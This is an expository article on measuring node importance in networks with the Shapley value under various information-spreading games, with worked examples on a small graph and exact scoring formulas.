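# The Shapley value as a measure of node importance when information spreads through a network

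## Networks, spreading and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and researchers have since used it to rank the nodes of a network by importance. They treat the nodes as players and define a group's worth as the number of nodes a message would reach if that group started spreading it. A node's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the group's worth when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the nodes could join.

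The Shapley value assesses people as members of groups because their circles of friends can overlap. If two people have the same forty friends, recruiting the second for a campaign after the first gains almost nothing. Counting each person's friends separately misses this overlap.

### Graphs and the example graph

A graph is a set of nodes together with edges that join pairs of them. In a social network, the nodes are people, and an edge might represent a friendship or a jointly written paper. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. A directed edge from u to v carries messages only from u to v. An undirected edge carries messages both ways, so it is equivalent to a pair of directed edges. A path is a chain of edges, each followed in a permitted direction, and v is reachable from u if a path leads from u to v.

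From here on, the example is an undirected graph with six nodes and the edges A–a1, A–a2, A–B, B–C, B–D and C–D.

```
a1            C
  \          /|
   A ------ B |
  /          \|
a2            D
```

A and B both have degree 3, C and D have degree 2, and a1 and a2 have degree 1. Despite their equal degree, A and B have neighbors that are connected differently. A message can reach a1 or a2 only through A, unless it starts there. B's neighbors C and D share an edge, so a message at one can reach the other without passing through B.

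### Two models of spreading

How far a message travels depends on how nodes pass it on. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, set out the two models of spreading that most later work uses. They wanted to know which few people a company should give free samples to if it then has to rely on word of mouth. In both models, a node is active if it has adopted the product or heard the message, and inactive otherwise. The nodes active at the start are called seeds. The process runs in steps, active nodes stay active, and the process ends when a step activates no new nodes.

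In the independent cascade model, every directed edge from v to w has a probability. When v becomes active, it has a single chance to activate each inactive neighbour w. The attempt succeeds with the probability on that edge, regardless of what has happened before. If it succeeds, w is active from the next step onward.

In one possible run on the six-node graph, every edge has probability 1/2 and A is the seed. In step 1, A tries to activate a1, a2 and B, and succeeds with a1 and B. In step 2, a1 has no inactive neighbour, while B tries to activate C and D and succeeds only with D. In step 3, D tries to activate C and succeeds, which is possible because its attempt is a separate event from B's. The process then stops with every node active except a2.

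In the linear threshold model, influence from neighbours accumulates instead of coming in separate attempts. Each node v has a weight for each of its neighbours, and these weights sum to at most 1. It also has a threshold, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before the process starts. The node becomes active as soon as the weights of its active neighbours sum to at least the threshold. The thresholds represent how readily different people adopt something after their friends do, and Kempe and colleagues draw them at random because their true values are unknown.

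Suppose each node in the example divides its weight evenly among its neighbours, so that C gives B and D 1/2 each and A gives each of its three neighbours 1/3. Suppose also that B is the seed and the thresholds are 0.4 for D, 0.7 for C and 0.5 for A. In step 1, B's weight of 1/2 is enough to activate D but not C, and its weight of 1/3 is too small to activate A. In step 2, both of C's neighbours are active and their weights sum to 1, so C becomes active. A remains at 1/3, below its threshold, so a1 and a2 also stay inactive. The process ends with three active nodes, B, C and D.

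Because both models involve chance, the natural measure of a seed set S is the expected number of nodes active at the end. Kempe and colleagues call this the influence of S and write it σ(S). In the cascade example with probability 1/2 and A as the only seed, A counts for 1, and a1, a2 and B each become active with probability 1/2. Once B is active, C becomes active with probability 5/8, because B activates it directly with probability 1/2 and, if that fails, the route through D works with probability 1/4. So C ends up active with probability 5/16, as does D. The influence of A is therefore 1 + 3/2 + 5/8, or 3.125 nodes.

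### Replaying the process on a live-edge graph

Both models look hard to analyse, and the cascade model does not specify the order in which several newly active nodes try to activate the same neighbour. Kempe and colleagues removed these difficulties by making all the random choices at the start.

In the cascade model, each attempt can be treated as the toss of a biased coin. Tossing the coin before v becomes active, and hiding the result until it is needed, does not change the outcome, so we can toss the coins for all edges in advance. We call an edge live if its coin came up as a success and blocked if not. Removing the blocked edges leaves a live-edge graph, in which a node ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from a seed. If there is such a path, activation travels along it one edge at a time. Conversely, any active node that is not a seed was activated by a neighbour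 across a live edge, and tracing these activations back must eventually lead to a seed. Since the existence of such a path does not depend on the order of attempts, the order does not affect which nodes end up active.

The run described above corresponds to a draw in which A–a1, A–B, B–D and C–D are live and A–a2 and B–C are blocked. One coin per undirected edge is enough when both directions have the same probability, because only the end that becomes active first uses it. A single draw determines the outcome for every seed set. In this one, seeding A reaches five nodes, and so does seeding C, because C leads to D, B, A and a1. Seeding a2 reaches only a2, while seeding A and a2 together reaches all six nodes. With six edges there are 64 possible draws, and σ(S) is the average number of nodes reachable from S across them, weighted by each draw's probability.

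For the linear threshold model, the analogous step of fixing all the thresholds in advance does not reduce spreading to reachability. If every threshold in the example is 0.8, seeding B or D alone activates no other node, but seeding both also activates C. No labelling of single edges as live or blocked can reproduce this behaviour.

In the construction that works, each node v picks at most one of its incoming edges, choosing each edge with probability equal to its weight and picking none with the remaining probability. The picked edge is live and the others are blocked. To see why this matches the threshold process, suppose that v is still inactive and that its active neighbours so far have total weight W. Its threshold is then uniformly distributed between W and 1, so if neighbours with a further weight w become active, v becomes active with probability w/(1 − W). Now suppose that the picks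 in the live-edge version are revealed gradually. At the same stage, v is known not to have picked an edge from the neighbours with total weight W, so the probability that it picked one from the new neighbours is again w/(1 − W). The two processes therefore agree at every step and produce the same distribution over final active sets. This agreement holds on average over thresholds, not for each setting of them, so the example with 0.8 does not contradict it.

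Reachability also explains why σ is submodular in both models, meaning that the gain from adding a given seed never increases as the group of seeds grows. In a fixed live-edge graph, a group of seeds reaches every node that at least one of its members can reach. A new seed adds only the nodes it can reach that the group does not, and enlarging the group can never increase their number. Since σ averages the number of nodes reached over draws of the live-edge graph, it has the same property.

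### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives each coalition C a worth v(C). A coalition is any subset of the players, and the empty coalition is worth 0. In a spreading game, the players are nodes, and a coalition's worth is the number, or expected number, of nodes active at the end if its members are the seeds. For example, Chen and Teng (2016) use σ as the characteristic function in *Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality*. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition C that does not contain i is v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), the change in worth when i joins.

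A player usually has many different marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join, and the Shapley value averages them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The randomness has a particular form. Imagine the players arriving at a meeting place one at a time, all n! orders being equally likely, and credit each player on arrival with its marginal contribution to those already there. The Shapley value φ(i) is player i's average credit:

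φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) )

Here the sum runs over all orders, and P stands for the set of players who come before i in the order at hand.

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i, and grouping those orders together gives a shorter sum. If C has c members, they can arrive in c! different sequences, then comes i, and the remaining players can follow in (n − c − 1)! sequences. Hence

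φ(i) = Σ ( c! (n − c − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

where the sum now runs over all coalitions C that leave out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C precede i in a random order. Another way to draw such a C is to pick its size from 0 to n − 1, all sizes being equally likely, and then to pick at random among the coalitions of that size. For the six-node graph the formula over orders has 720 terms for each node, and the formula over coalitions has 32.

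### A path of three nodes, in full

Let x, y and z form a path, with edges x–y and y–z. In the one-step game, the message travels across a single edge and stops, so a coalition is worth the number of distinct nodes among its members and their direct neighbours. The coalitions {x} and {z} are each worth 2, because x and z each reach only themselves and y. The coalition {y} is worth 3, and so is every coalition with two or three members. The six orders give the following marginal contributions.

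| Order of joining | x adds | y adds | z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x, z, y | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| y, x, z | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| y, z, x | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| z, x, y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z, y, x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Shapley score | 5/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

The three scores sum to 3, the number of nodes. The formula over coalitions gives the same result. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Node x adds 2 to the empty coalition, 1 to {z} and nothing to {y} or {y, z}, so its score is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

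On their own, the three nodes reach 2, 3 and 2 nodes. These add up to 7, although the graph has only three nodes, because some nodes are counted more than once. Averaging over the orders removes this double counting. Node y still ranks first, but its score of 4/3 is far below the 3 nodes it reaches alone, because in four of the six orders another node has already reached part of the path before y joins.

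### The four conditions

There are many ways to average marginal contributions. Shapley justified his by proving that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions in every game.

- Efficiency: the players' scores sum to v(N), the worth of the coalition of all players.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same score.
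- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if the worth of every coalition in one game is the sum of its worths in two other games, then each player's score in that game is the sum of its scores in the two others.

Textbooks sometimes group the conditions differently. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, states three axioms, one of which, the "carrier" axiom, covers both efficiency and the null player.

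In a spreading game, efficiency means that the scores sum to n, because all n nodes are active when all are seeds. The average score is therefore 1, so a score of 4/3 is above average on any graph. Symmetry gives a1 and a2 equal scores in the example graph as long as the spreading rule treats them alike, and the same holds for C and D. The null-player condition never applies directly, because every seed activates at least itself and so adds at least 1 to the empty coalition. That coalition has weight 1/n, so no score can fall below 1/n.

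The later analysis relies most on additivity. Because scores also scale when all worths scale, a player's score in a weighted average of games is the weighted average of the player's scores in those games. Narahari illustrates this with a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expected payoff before the toss is the average of the payoffs in the two games that could follow. A spreading game works the same way, with a coin toss for every edge. Its worth function is an average over live-edge graphs, so a node's Shapley score is the average of its scores in the separate live-edge graphs, where nothing is random.

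A short argument shows that no other rule meets these conditions. For any non-empty set D of players, take the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of D and 0 otherwise. Players outside D never add anything, so they must get 0. The members of D are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares. By efficiency the shares sum to 1, so each member gets 1 divided by the size of D. The same reasoning applies if the coalition is worth some number other than 1. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 of these games, one for each non-empty set, and every game on the same players can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of them. Additivity therefore determines the scores in every game.

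These multiples are called Harsanyi dividends, which Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018) explain in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* as the synergy specific to each coalition. In the three-node path, the dividends are 2, 3 and 2 for x, y and z alone, −2 for {x, y}, −2 for {y, z}, −1 for {x, z} and +1 for all three together. The negative dividends correct for overlaps. For example, x and y both reach x and y, so the dividend of {x, y} is −2. The +1 adds back y, which all three nodes reach and which the pairwise corrections subtract once too often. Each coalition's dividend is split equally among its members, so x gets 2 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/3, which is again 5/6.

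### Where the idea came from

The first game-theoretic measure of a node's importance was based on the Banzhaf index rather than the Shapley value. Grofman and Owen (1982) introduced it in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measuring Degree of Centrality in Social Networks*. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that voter. In their version, a winning coalition is a communication path from one person to another, and a member is decisive if the others cannot make the connection without it. The path x–y–z has six such coalitions, counting each direction separately. Node y is decisive in all six and the end nodes in four each, which gives x, y and z shares of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Grofman and Owen knew that they could have used the Shapley–Shubik index, the Shapley value's counterpart for voting. They preferred the Banzhaf index because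 its decisive members were easier to handle on a network than the pivotal voters used by the Shapley–Shubik index.

According to *Efficient Computation of Semivalues for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Szczepański and colleagues, 2018), van den Brink and Gilles (2000) applied the Shapley value to directed networks of dominance. In their game, a node receives 1/k for each node it dominates, where k is the number of nodes that dominate that same node. Gómez, González-Arangüena and colleagues (2003), in *Centrality and power in social networks*, start with a game that describes the interests people have in dealing with one another, then restrict it to the cooperation that the graph permits. They define a person's centrality as the person's Shapley value in the restricted game minus that in the original game, which measures the power the person gains or loses through position in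 the network.

That measure needs a game from outside the network. Suri and Narahari (2008), in *Determining the Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using the Shapley Value*, built the game from the graph alone, to find a small set of researchers who had together written papers with as many others as possible. Any set of nodes can form a coalition, whether or not edges join its members, and its value is the number of nodes adjacent to at least one member. Read literally, this definition leaves out members that have no neighbour inside the coalition, so {x} on the three-node path would be worth 1. Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, count the members along with their neighbours. This is the one-step game in the table above, and like the spreading models, it treats a seed as active from the start.

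## Deciding what a coalition is worth

The Shapley formula requires a worth for every coalition, and a graph alone does not define one. An analyst has to decide how far a message travels from its seeds, whether the seeds count towards the total, how likely each edge is to transmit the message, and whether every set of nodes can form a coalition. These decisions depend on the application, and each can change the ranking of the nodes.

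In the formulas below, S stands for a coalition, because C is already a node in the example graph. Γ(u) is the set of node u's neighbours, and |X| is the number of elements in a set X.

### How far influence reaches

The one-step game has the shortest reach:

v(S) = |{u : u ∈ S or Γ(u) ∩ S ≠ ∅}|

It suits cases where people who hear the message have no reason to pass it on. *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (Shen, Gilad and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends free products to reviewers. The reviewers' audiences read the reviews but get no product, so they have nothing to review themselves.

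Sometimes one active neighbour is not enough. In the threshold game, a node outside the coalition counts only if at least k of its neighbours are members:

v(S) = |{u : u ∈ S or |Γ(u) ∩ S| ≥ k}|

With k = 1, this is the one-step game. Michalak and colleagues motivate larger values of k with an example from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in which a teenager watches what friends do when deciding whether to try drugs. They also allow each node its own k. A node with fewer than k neighbours can never have k of them in the coalition, so when k = 2, a1 and a2 count towards a coalition's value only if they belong to it.

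The threshold game applies its rule only once, so it doesn't count nodes that would become active in a second round. With k = 2, the coalition {A, C} is worth 3 because it activates B, which has both as neighbours. If B could then help to activate others, D would have two active neighbours, B and C, and the coalition would be worth 4.

Where some ties are stronger than others, a sum of edge weights can replace the count of neighbours. A node outside the coalition then counts if the weights of its edges from members total at least its own threshold. This is one round of the linear threshold model with fixed thresholds. According to Tarkowski and colleagues, Narayanam and Narahari (2010) run that model until no more nodes become active and take the number of active nodes as the coalition's worth.

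The one-step game can also grow by allowing more steps. Let d(S, u) be the length of the shortest path to u from the nearest member of S. In the distance game, a coalition is worth all the nodes within a fixed cut-off r:

v(S) = |{u : d(S, u) ≤ r}|

Setting r = 1 gives the one-step game. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of node metrics, lists the one-step, threshold and distance games under its entry for the Shapley value.

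A cut-off is crude, because a friend and a friend of a friend count equally if both lie within r, and a node just beyond r counts for nothing. Michalak and colleagues expect a Facebook user to have more influence on friends than on friends of friends, and a computer virus to infect a neighbouring machine sooner than one two hops away. They therefore define a game in which a node's contribution fades with distance:

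v(S) = Σ f(d(S, u)), summed over all nodes u

The function f is positive and never increases with distance. One choice is f(d) = 1/(1 + d), which gives 1 for a member, 1/2 for a neighbour and 1/3 for a node two steps away.

The fading game is a weighted sum of distance games. In the example graph, no two nodes are more than three steps apart, so the sum needs only the games with r = 0 to r = 3. With f(d) = 1/(1 + d), their weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/4, in that order. A node two steps away from the coalition counts only in the games with r = 2 and r = 3, so it adds 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3, which equals f(2). Because the Shapley value is additive, each node's score in the fading game is the sum of its scores in the distance games, with the same weights.

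In all the games so far, the coalition determines exactly which nodes it reaches. The cascade game, which Chen and Teng study, replaces this certainty with an expectation:

σ(S) = Σ Pr(u is active at the end if S is the seed set), summed over all nodes u

Shen and colleagues also consider cascades that stop after a set number of steps. If the cascade stops after one step, a node u outside S is active with probability

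1 − Π (1 − p(w, u)), multiplied over the members w of S that are neighbours of u

where p(w, u) is the probability that w activates u. If every probability is 1, stopping after one step gives the one-step game, and stopping after r steps gives the distance game with cut-off r.

Chen, Teng and Zhang (2018), in *A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality*, extend this link to fading games. They replace the distance to a node with the number of steps a cascade takes to activate it, or infinity if it never does. They apply f to these numbers and average over runs, so with f(d) = 1/(1 + d) an early activation is worth more than a late one. They prove that this is the only way to carry the Shapley score of a distance-based game over to random spreading under two conditions. Renaming the nodes must not affect the scores, and if chance decides which of two spreading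 processes takes place, each node's score must be the average of its scores in the two, weighted by their probabilities.

### The games side by side

Three coalitions on the six-node graph are enough to show how much the games disagree.

| Game | {A} | {a1, a2} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Threshold, k = 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Distance, r = 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Fading, f(d) = 1/(1 + d) | 3.17 | 3.33 | 4 |
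| Cascade, probability 1/2 | 3.125 | 3.59 | 4.25 |
| Cascade, probability 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the one-step game, A and B together cover the whole graph. In the threshold game with k = 2, they win over nobody, because each of the other four nodes has only one of them as a neighbour. The pair a1 and a2 does better in the threshold game because both are neighbours of A. Both are needed to win over A when k = 2, whereas either one alone would cover it in the one-step game.

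When a1 and a2 are the seeds, A stays inactive only if both attempts to activate it fail, so it becomes active with probability 3/4. B becomes active with probability 3/8, and C and D with probability 15/64 each. Adding these probabilities to the two seeds gives {a1, a2} a cascade value of 3.59.

When transmission is certain, any seed reaches the whole graph, so every non-empty coalition is worth 6. The first node to join adds 6 and the rest add nothing. Each node is equally likely to be first, so all six tie with a score of 1. The distance game with r = 3 gives the same result. When the transmission probability is 0, every coalition is worth its own size, so every node again scores 1.

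The differences are just as large on real networks. In *Sphere of Influence Centrality via Shapley Values*, Dharmawan, Limanta and colleagues (2026) ranked the nodes of three networks by Shapley score and counted how many top-ranked nodes they needed to reach half of each network. In a network of Facebook pages for TV shows, they needed 134 nodes in the one-step game, 2 in the distance game with r = 3 and 902 in the threshold game with k = 2. For Cora, a citation network of machine-learning papers, the numbers were 99, 26 and 995.

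On a network of European roads, going from one step to three lowered the number only from 134 to 131. This is surprising, because a group that covers half the network in one step covers at least as much in three, and usually far more. The drop was probably small because the top-ranked nodes in the three-step game lie close together and cover many of the same nodes.

### Whether the seeds count

All the formulas above include the seeds among the nodes reached. A company that has paid its seeds may care only about the other people they bring in. Shen and colleagues similarly leave seeds out because they are active before anything spreads.

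The simplest way to leave out a coalition's own members is to subtract its size and use v(S) − |S|. In the game where a coalition is worth its size, every node adds 1 whenever it joins, so every node scores 1. By additivity, subtracting this game lowers each score by exactly 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The scores now sum to 0, because the coalition of all nodes has no other nodes to reach. On the three-node path x–y–z from the previous section, the one-step scores of 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6 become −1/6, 1/3 and −1/6.

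Adamczewski, Matejczyk and Michalak (2014), in *How good is the Shapley value-based approach to the influence maximization problem?*, start from this version of the one-step game but correct it differently. A node's one-step score is a sum of probabilities, one for bringing in the node itself and one for bringing in each of its neighbours. They drop the first probability, arguing that a node cannot infect itself. This probability varies from node to node, so dropping it can change the ranking of the nodes.

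Counting a node's own activation can change the ranking. If an isolated node w is added to the three-node path x–y–z, w always adds only itself, so it scores 1. Node x adds itself when it joins before y, which has probability 1/2, and adds y when it joins before both y and z, which has probability 1/3. Its score is therefore 5/6, which ranks it below w. Without the self-activation terms, x scores 1/3 and w scores 0, so x ranks above w.

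The same reversal can occur in connected graphs. A node brings in a neighbour u if it joins before u and all of u's other neighbours. A node whose only neighbour has three edges therefore scores 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a node whose two neighbours have five edges each scores 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. Without the self-activation terms, 1/2 and 1/3, the scores are 1/4 and 1/3, so the second node ranks higher.

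Dropping the term also means that the scores no longer sum to the worth of the full coalition. On the three-node path, the shortened scores are 1/3, 1 and 1/3, which sum to 5/3, but the full coalition is worth 3 if seeds count and 0 if they do not. Subtracting the coalition's size is therefore the cleaner choice when seeds should not count.

The phrase "number of neighbours" can also describe another version of the game. *Group based Centrality for Immunization of Complex Networks* (2018) treats counting a coalition's neighbours and counting its members and neighbours together as equivalent for the Shapley value. The two do produce the same ranking if "neighbours" means nodes outside the coalition. But the score game, which Tarkowski and colleagues trace to van den Brink and Borm (1994), also counts a member if another member has an edge to it. In that game, the isolated node w scores 0 because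 it never adds anything, while x scores 1/2 because it adds y unless z has already joined. This ranks x above w, the reverse of their order in the one-step game.

Shen and colleagues want to divide credit among influencers a company has already chosen, rather than rank a whole network, so only those influencers are players. A coalition is worth the expected number of other people it activates when the remaining influencers and all their edges are removed from the network.

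Removing the chosen people who are outside the coalition makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose the company has chosen A and a1, and transmission is certain. A alone reaches a2, B, C and D, so it is worth 4. a1 alone reaches nobody, because its only edge leads to A, which has been removed. A therefore gets a score of 4 and a1 gets 0. If A stayed in the network as an ordinary person, a1 could reach the same four people through A, and each would get 2.

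### Direction and weights

In a directed graph, a coalition reaches only the nodes that its outgoing edges lead to. Edges in the data do not always point in the direction of influence. A citation points from the later paper to the earlier one that influenced it, so an analyst who wants to follow influence has to reverse the edge.

Making a single edge directed can change the game a great deal. Suppose the edge A–B carries messages only from A to B, and transmission is certain. A, a1 and a2 can still reach all six nodes, but B, C and D can reach only one another, so any coalition drawn from those three is worth 3. The scores, which were all equal when the edge was undirected, are no longer all equal.

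Edge weights also need care, because Michalak and colleagues treat them as lengths in the distance and fading games but as strengths of influence in the weighted threshold game. They mention co-authorship networks in which an edge's weight grows with the number of joint papers. If these weights were used as lengths, the most frequent collaborators would be furthest apart, so the analyst has to convert the weights first, for instance by taking reciprocals.

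### Where the transmission probabilities come from

The cascade game needs a transmission probability for every directed edge. The simplest choice is a single value for all edges, and Kempe and colleagues did this in some of their experiments, using 1% and 10%. In others, they gave each edge into a node with m neighbours a probability of 1/m, so one friend has less effect on a person with many friends than on a person with few.

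The choice between these assumptions can change which node reaches more people. In the example graph with probability 1/2 on every edge, A reaches 3.125 nodes on average and B reaches 3.25. Under the degree rule, A always activates a1 and a2, because each has no other neighbour, and activates B with probability 1/3. A then reaches 3.75 nodes on average, while B still reaches 3.25.

Probabilities can also be learned from logs of what users did, using a method by Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan (2010) that Michalak and colleagues cite. Such logs are often unavailable, which Shen and colleagues attribute to privacy, the limits of tracking and scale. Even a complete log records only who acted after whom, not why, so if one friend buys a book after another, the reason may be similar tastes rather than influence.

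Michalak and colleagues' main argument for simple games is that data are scarce. The one-step game needs no probabilities, and the threshold game needs only a value for k. But the one-step game still makes assumptions about transmission, because it is equivalent to a cascade in which every attempt succeeds and no recipient passes the message on. An analyst who finds that implausible might do better with a rough guess at the probabilities.

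### Which sets may form a coalition

All the games above follow Suri and Narahari in letting any set of nodes form a coalition. This makes sense for spreading, because a company can give free samples to two people who have never met. In other applications, members achieve something together only if they can communicate.

Myerson (1977) built this requirement into the game, as Tarkowski and colleagues explain. His method splits a coalition into connected components, the largest groups whose members can all reach one another without leaving the coalition, and adds up what the components are worth:

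v_M(S) = Σ v(K), summed over the connected components K of S

The Shapley value of this restricted game is called the Myerson value of the original one.

Suppose a coalition is worth the square of its size, which equals 1 for each member plus 2 for each pair of members. Without a graph, all six nodes are interchangeable and score 6 each. In the restricted game on the example graph, a pair adds its 2 only if the coalition contains a path between the two nodes. Every such path includes all the nodes of the shortest one, so those nodes share the 2 equally. For the pair a1 and B, for instance, a1, A and B each receive 2/3.

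Adding up all 15 pairs and each node's own 1 gives Myerson values of 28/3 for A, 26/3 for B, 14/3 each for C and D, and 13/3 each for a1 and a2. Gómez and colleagues proposed measuring a node's centrality as its Myerson value minus the 6 it would get without the graph. A gains 10/3 from its position and B gains 8/3, while C and D lose 4/3 each and a1 and a2 lose 5/3 each.

Myerson's restriction does not suit spreading games because it brings back the double counting that a measure of joint reach should remove. In the one-step game, {a1, a2} reaches three nodes. No edge joins its two members, so the restriction adds their separate worths, 2 + 2 = 4, and counts A twice. The restriction lowers the worth of a disconnected group whose members would gain from working together, but raises the worth of one whose members reach the same people.

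A stricter rule makes every disconnected coalition worth 0. Tarkowski and colleagues credit it to Amer and Giménez (2004) and report that Lindelauf and colleagues (2013) used a more general version to analyse terrorist networks. They also report the objection that it overstates a node's importance in holding such a network together. In a spreading game, the rule would make {a1, a2} worth 0, although the pair reaches A.

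### Diminishing returns

Two properties of a worth function matter for choosing seeds, because the standard guarantee for picking them one at a time depends on both. A function is monotone if adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. It is submodular, as σ is, if a node's gain never increases as the coalition grows:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S ⊆ T and i ∉ T

All the games in the table are monotone. Subtracting a coalition's size from its value destroys monotonicity. In the one-step game, for example, adding a1 to {A} reduces the number of neighbours outside the coalition from three to two. The subtraction does not affect submodularity, because it lowers every marginal contribution by the same amount.

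The reachability argument for σ's submodularity also applies to the one-step game, where each node reaches a fixed set of nodes, namely itself and its neighbours. In the example graph, the new nodes reached by adding a2 are a2 and A if the coalition is empty, only a2 if it is {a1}, and none if it is {A}.

The argument extends to the distance game, where a node's set contains every node within distance r. It therefore also extends to the fading game, which is a weighted sum of distance games.

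The threshold game is not submodular. With k = 2, a2 adds 1 (itself) to the empty coalition but 2 to {a1}, because A then has two neighbours in the coalition and also counts. Returns do not always increase either. A adds 1 to the empty coalition but nothing to {a1, a2}, whose value already includes A.

Fixed thresholds cause this failure, and the linear threshold model avoids it by averaging over random thresholds. Chen and colleagues mention another exception, the "critical set" processes that Chen and Teng used to characterise their measures. In these processes, a node becomes active only if every node in a given set of other nodes has been seeded, so the last member of the set to join the coalition gets all the credit.

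Dharmawan and colleagues state that the threshold game, like the one-step game, is submodular, and they use this to guarantee how well their selected nodes perform. The example of a1 and a2 shows that the threshold game is not always submodular, so any such guarantee needs a different argument.

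## Exact scores when influence stops at a fixed distance

Computing Shapley scores directly from the definition requires the worth of every coalition, and a network of 50 nodes has more than 10¹⁵ coalitions. Suri and Narahari instead sampled random orders, which gives only estimates. Michalak and colleagues found formulas that give the exact scores for the one-step, threshold, distance and fading games. In *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, Szczepański (2015) credits the algorithms to Aadithya, one of his co-authors.

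By definition, a node v's score depends on how many nodes it adds to those the coalition reaches. To derive the formulas, it is easier to pick a node u that the coalition may reach and ask which node gets the credit for reaching it.

### Splitting each node's credit

In the one-step game, a node u counts as soon as the coalition contains any member of u's group, which consists of u and its neighbours. When all nodes join in a random order, the first member of the group to arrive adds one unit to the coalition's worth through u, and later members add nothing through u. The group has 1 + deg(u) members, where deg(u) is the degree of u. Each is equally likely to arrive first, so each receives an average credit of 1/(1 + deg(u)) for u.

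A node v belongs to its own group and to the groups of its neighbours. Adding up its shares gives its score:

φ(v) = 1/(1 + deg(v)) + Σ 1/(1 + deg(u)), summed over the neighbours u of v

The four conditions that define the Shapley value lead to the same formula, because the one-step game is the sum of n small games, one for each node u. In u's game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a member of u's group and 0 otherwise.

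In the example graph, A and B have degree 3, so each of their units splits four ways. The units of C and D each split three ways, and those of a1 and a2 each split two ways. Each column below shows which nodes receive shares of one node's unit.

| Receiver | A's unit | B's unit | C's unit | D's unit | a1's unit | a2's unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
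| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1.167 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.917 |
| D | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.917 |
| a1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

A and B have the same degree, and each gets 1/4 of its own unit and 1/4 of the other's. They get different amounts from their remaining neighbours, because A shares a1's unit only with a1, while B shares C's unit with both C and D. To score high, a node therefore needs many neighbours that have few neighbours of their own. Michalak and colleagues connect this with an older observation in the study of networks, that "power comes from being connected to those who are powerless".

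They also infer that a new edge between a powerful and a powerless node strengthens the powerful one and weakens the other, but the powerless node does not always lose. Suppose a new edge joins v to u. Node v gains a share of u's unit, 1/(2 + deg(u)), but must split its own unit with one more node and so loses 1/((1 + deg(v))(2 + deg(v))), with both degrees taken before the change. A node of degree 1 loses overall only if its new neighbour already had more than four edges. In the example graph, an edge between a1 and B would raise B from 1.167 to 1.45 and a1 from 0.75 to 0.783. Most of this gain would come from A, which would fall from 1.5 to 1.283 because it would no longer be a1's only neighbour.

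In a directed graph, u's group consists of u and the nodes with an edge to u, so the number of incoming edges replaces the degree. If the edge A–B carries messages only from A to B, B drops out of A's group and A's unit splits three ways. A's score rises to 1.583 and B's falls to 0.917, the same as C's and D's.

An algorithm can hand out the shares one unit at a time, with all scores starting at 0:

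```
for each node u:
    share = 1 / (1 + degree of u)
    add share to the score of u
    for each neighbour v of u:
        add share to the score of v
```

The loop visits every node once and every edge twice, so its running time on a network with n nodes and m edges is O(n + m), growing at most in proportion to the network's size. Michalak and colleagues' version took 0.43 milliseconds on a map of the power grid in the western United States, with 4,940 nodes and 6,594 edges.

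### An older equal split

Van den Brink and Gilles's earlier measure of dominance also divides a node equally among those who can claim it, except that u gets no part of its own unit, so a node that dominates nobody scores 0. *Characterizations of the Beta and the Degree Network Power Measure* (van den Brink, Borm and colleagues, 2008) applied the Shapley value to a game of this family on networks whose links run both ways.

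Gilles and Mallozzi (2023), in *Game theoretic foundations of the Gately power measure for directed networks*, point out that two different games lead to the dominance measure. In the first, a coalition controls u if it contains at least one of the nodes that dominate u, while in the second it must contain all of them. Both games give the same measure because the credit for u goes to the first of these nodes to join in the first game and the last to join in the second, and each node is as likely to join last as first.

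The same holds for the one-step game. If u counted only once u and all its neighbours had joined, A would still score 1.5 and B 1.167, but {A} would be worth 0 instead of 4. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether neighbours can stand in for one another or are useless without one another, so they need to know which game produced the scores.

### Reaching beyond direct neighbours

For the distance game with cut-off r, only the group changes. It now contains every node within distance r of u, including u. If b(u) is the number of nodes in it, each gets 1/b(u), and

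φ(v) = Σ 1/b(u), summed over all nodes u within distance r of v, including v

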